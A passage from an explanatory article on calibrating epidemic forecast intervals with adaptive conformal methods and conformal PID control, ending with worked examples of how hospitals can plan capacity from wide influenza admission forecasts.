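The next table applies the method to series B, the hypothetical epidemic, with γ = 0.05. Each forecast repeats the latest count, and the 20 errors before week 11 were 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 cases.

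| Week | αₜ | Forecast | 90% interval | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.100 | 100 | 82–118 | 400 | Miss |
| 12 | 0.055 | 400 | 380–420 | 800 | Miss |
| 13 | 0.010 | 800 | 400–1,200 | 400 | Hit |
| 14 | 0.015 | 400 | 0–800 | 100 | Hit |

Without the update, the interval for week 13 would have been 780 to 820 and would also have missed the observed incidence. But even with the update, the method misses both weeks when incidence rises, and its intervals become wide enough only when the epidemic is already declining.

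A single reporting artefact can make the intervals almost useless for months. In series A, where the jump to 400 is a backlog, the intervals miss in weeks 11 and 12, then extend 300 cases in each direction from week 13 to week 23, although incidence never changed.

Repeated misses can also push αₜ below zero. If the interval in week 13 had missed as well, αₜ would have fallen to −0.035, and the program would have returned an interval without any limits.

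Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run, whatever the data look like. After T forecasts, its distance from α is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With the settings used here, this is 19/T. The guarantee therefore allows a miss rate of up to 47% after one year of weekly forecasts and 14% after ten years. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used for stock prices, it allows 45% even after ten years. These are worst cases, and actual coverage is usually closer to the target.

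The guarantee also holds only on average over time, not for any particular week. A 90% interval may miss in 52 of 520 weeks, and those misses could include the first five weeks of ten epidemics. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than that of standard conformal prediction.

The delay is longer for forecasts several weeks ahead. If an interval issued in week 7 for week 11 misses the observed incidence, the forecaster learns this only in week 11. By then, the intervals for weeks 12 to 14 have already been issued, and the first corrected one is for week 15.

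In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) run several step sizes in parallel and favour those that have recently worked best, so the method can switch to larger steps after an abrupt change. They found that it adapted well to COVID-19 case counts, but it still adjusts only in response to past errors.

*TREA-Net* (2026) used a related method for dengue in Malaysia and Mexico. In four regions chosen for illustration, 90% intervals for forecasts eight weeks ahead contained nearly all the counts. Four regions are too few to show how the intervals perform in a sudden outbreak.

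### Conformal PID control

In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) borrow a three-part method that engineers use to keep machines at a set temperature or speed.

*Quantile tracking* adjusts the interval's width directly, in numbers of cases or deaths. For a 90% interval and a step of 100, each miss moves both ends of the interval 90 further from the forecast, and each hit moves them 10 closer. This avoids the infinitely wide intervals of the earlier method. *Error integration* adds a further correction when misses have accumulated over a long period. The *scorecaster* is a second model that predicts how large the next error will be, so it is the only part that can widen an interval before the first miss.

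Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on the US hub ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. The scorecaster used recent errors, cases and deaths from all 50 states.

| 80% intervals, late 2020 to late 2022 | Hub ensemble | With PID control |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in ten weeks of the first winter wave | 20% | 70% |
| Coverage over the whole period | 82% | 86% |
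| Longest run of misses | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Average width in deaths | 625 | 858 |

The ensemble's average coverage was almost exactly right, even though its intervals missed eight of ten weeks in the winter wave. PID control corrected most of these misses, but its intervals were 37% wider on average.

The scorecaster helped because the wave reached most states at similar times, so forecast errors in other states gave early warning for California. The first state hit by a new wave would not have this advantage. A scorecaster for case forecasts would also lack an early signal like the one cases give for deaths. Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that a scorecaster can make intervals less stable if the errors have no predictable pattern.

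### Planning with a wide interval

Better calibration often means wider intervals. In mid-February 2026, the forecast for influenza admissions two weeks later ranged from 4,100 to 24,000, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026). A hospital that usually receives one in a thousand of these patients would have to expect 4 to 24, before allowing for local differences.

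A planner can still use such a forecast by asking how likely admissions are to exceed capacity. Suppose a hospital can admit 120 influenza patients next week and has this forecast:

| Percentile | 10th | 50th | 80th | 90th | 97.5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 250 |

The 80th percentile of the forecast is 120, which equals the hospital's capacity, so the chance of exceeding capacity is 20%. If an extra ward costs $50,000 and prevents a $400,000 loss when the hospital would otherwise be full, opening it is worthwhile if that chance is above 50,000 / 400,000, or 12.5%. The hospital should therefore open the ward, even though the median forecast is well below capacity.

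The hospital can choose how many beds to prepare in the same way. If being one bed short is nine times as bad as having one bed empty, it should prepare for the 90th percentile, or 160 patients. In both cases, the decision depends on the upper part of the forecast, so an interval that is too narrow would lead the hospital to prepare too little.

The stated probability may be wrong, since counts often exceed a forecast's upper limits during rapid growth. The planner should check how often admissions exceeded the forecast's 80th percentile across all past weeks when they had just risen sharply. If they did so 40% of the time, the hospital should plan for a 40% chance of exceeding it rather than the stated 20%.

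Weekly percentiles are also not enough to calculate the risk over a whole month. If the chance of exceeding hospital capacity is 20% in each of four weeks, the chance of exceeding it at least once could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 20% if the hospital would exceed capacity either in all four weeks or in none, and 80% if it would never do so in more than one. A forecaster can estimate the monthly risk by simulating complete epidemic curves and calculating the share that exceed capacity in at least one week.

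Hospitals can reduce the harm from uncertain forecasts by deciding in stages. A manager might put extra staff on call this week and postpone planned operations only if next week's count confirms the rise. This works if the hospital can open beds faster than the epidemic grows. If admissions double every week and a new ward takes three weeks to staff, a hospital that waits one week will open the ward when admissions are sixteen times today's level, instead of eight times.

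Forecasts of direction may be more reliable than forecasts of numbers. In 2022–23, FluSight began experimentally collecting the probabilities that admissions would rise or fall. Mathis and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of these forecasts could preserve information that is lost when models agree on a rise but disagree on when it will peak. A hospital could use a high probability of a rise to decide when to start preparing, but would still need the upper percentiles of forecast admissions to decide how many beds to add.
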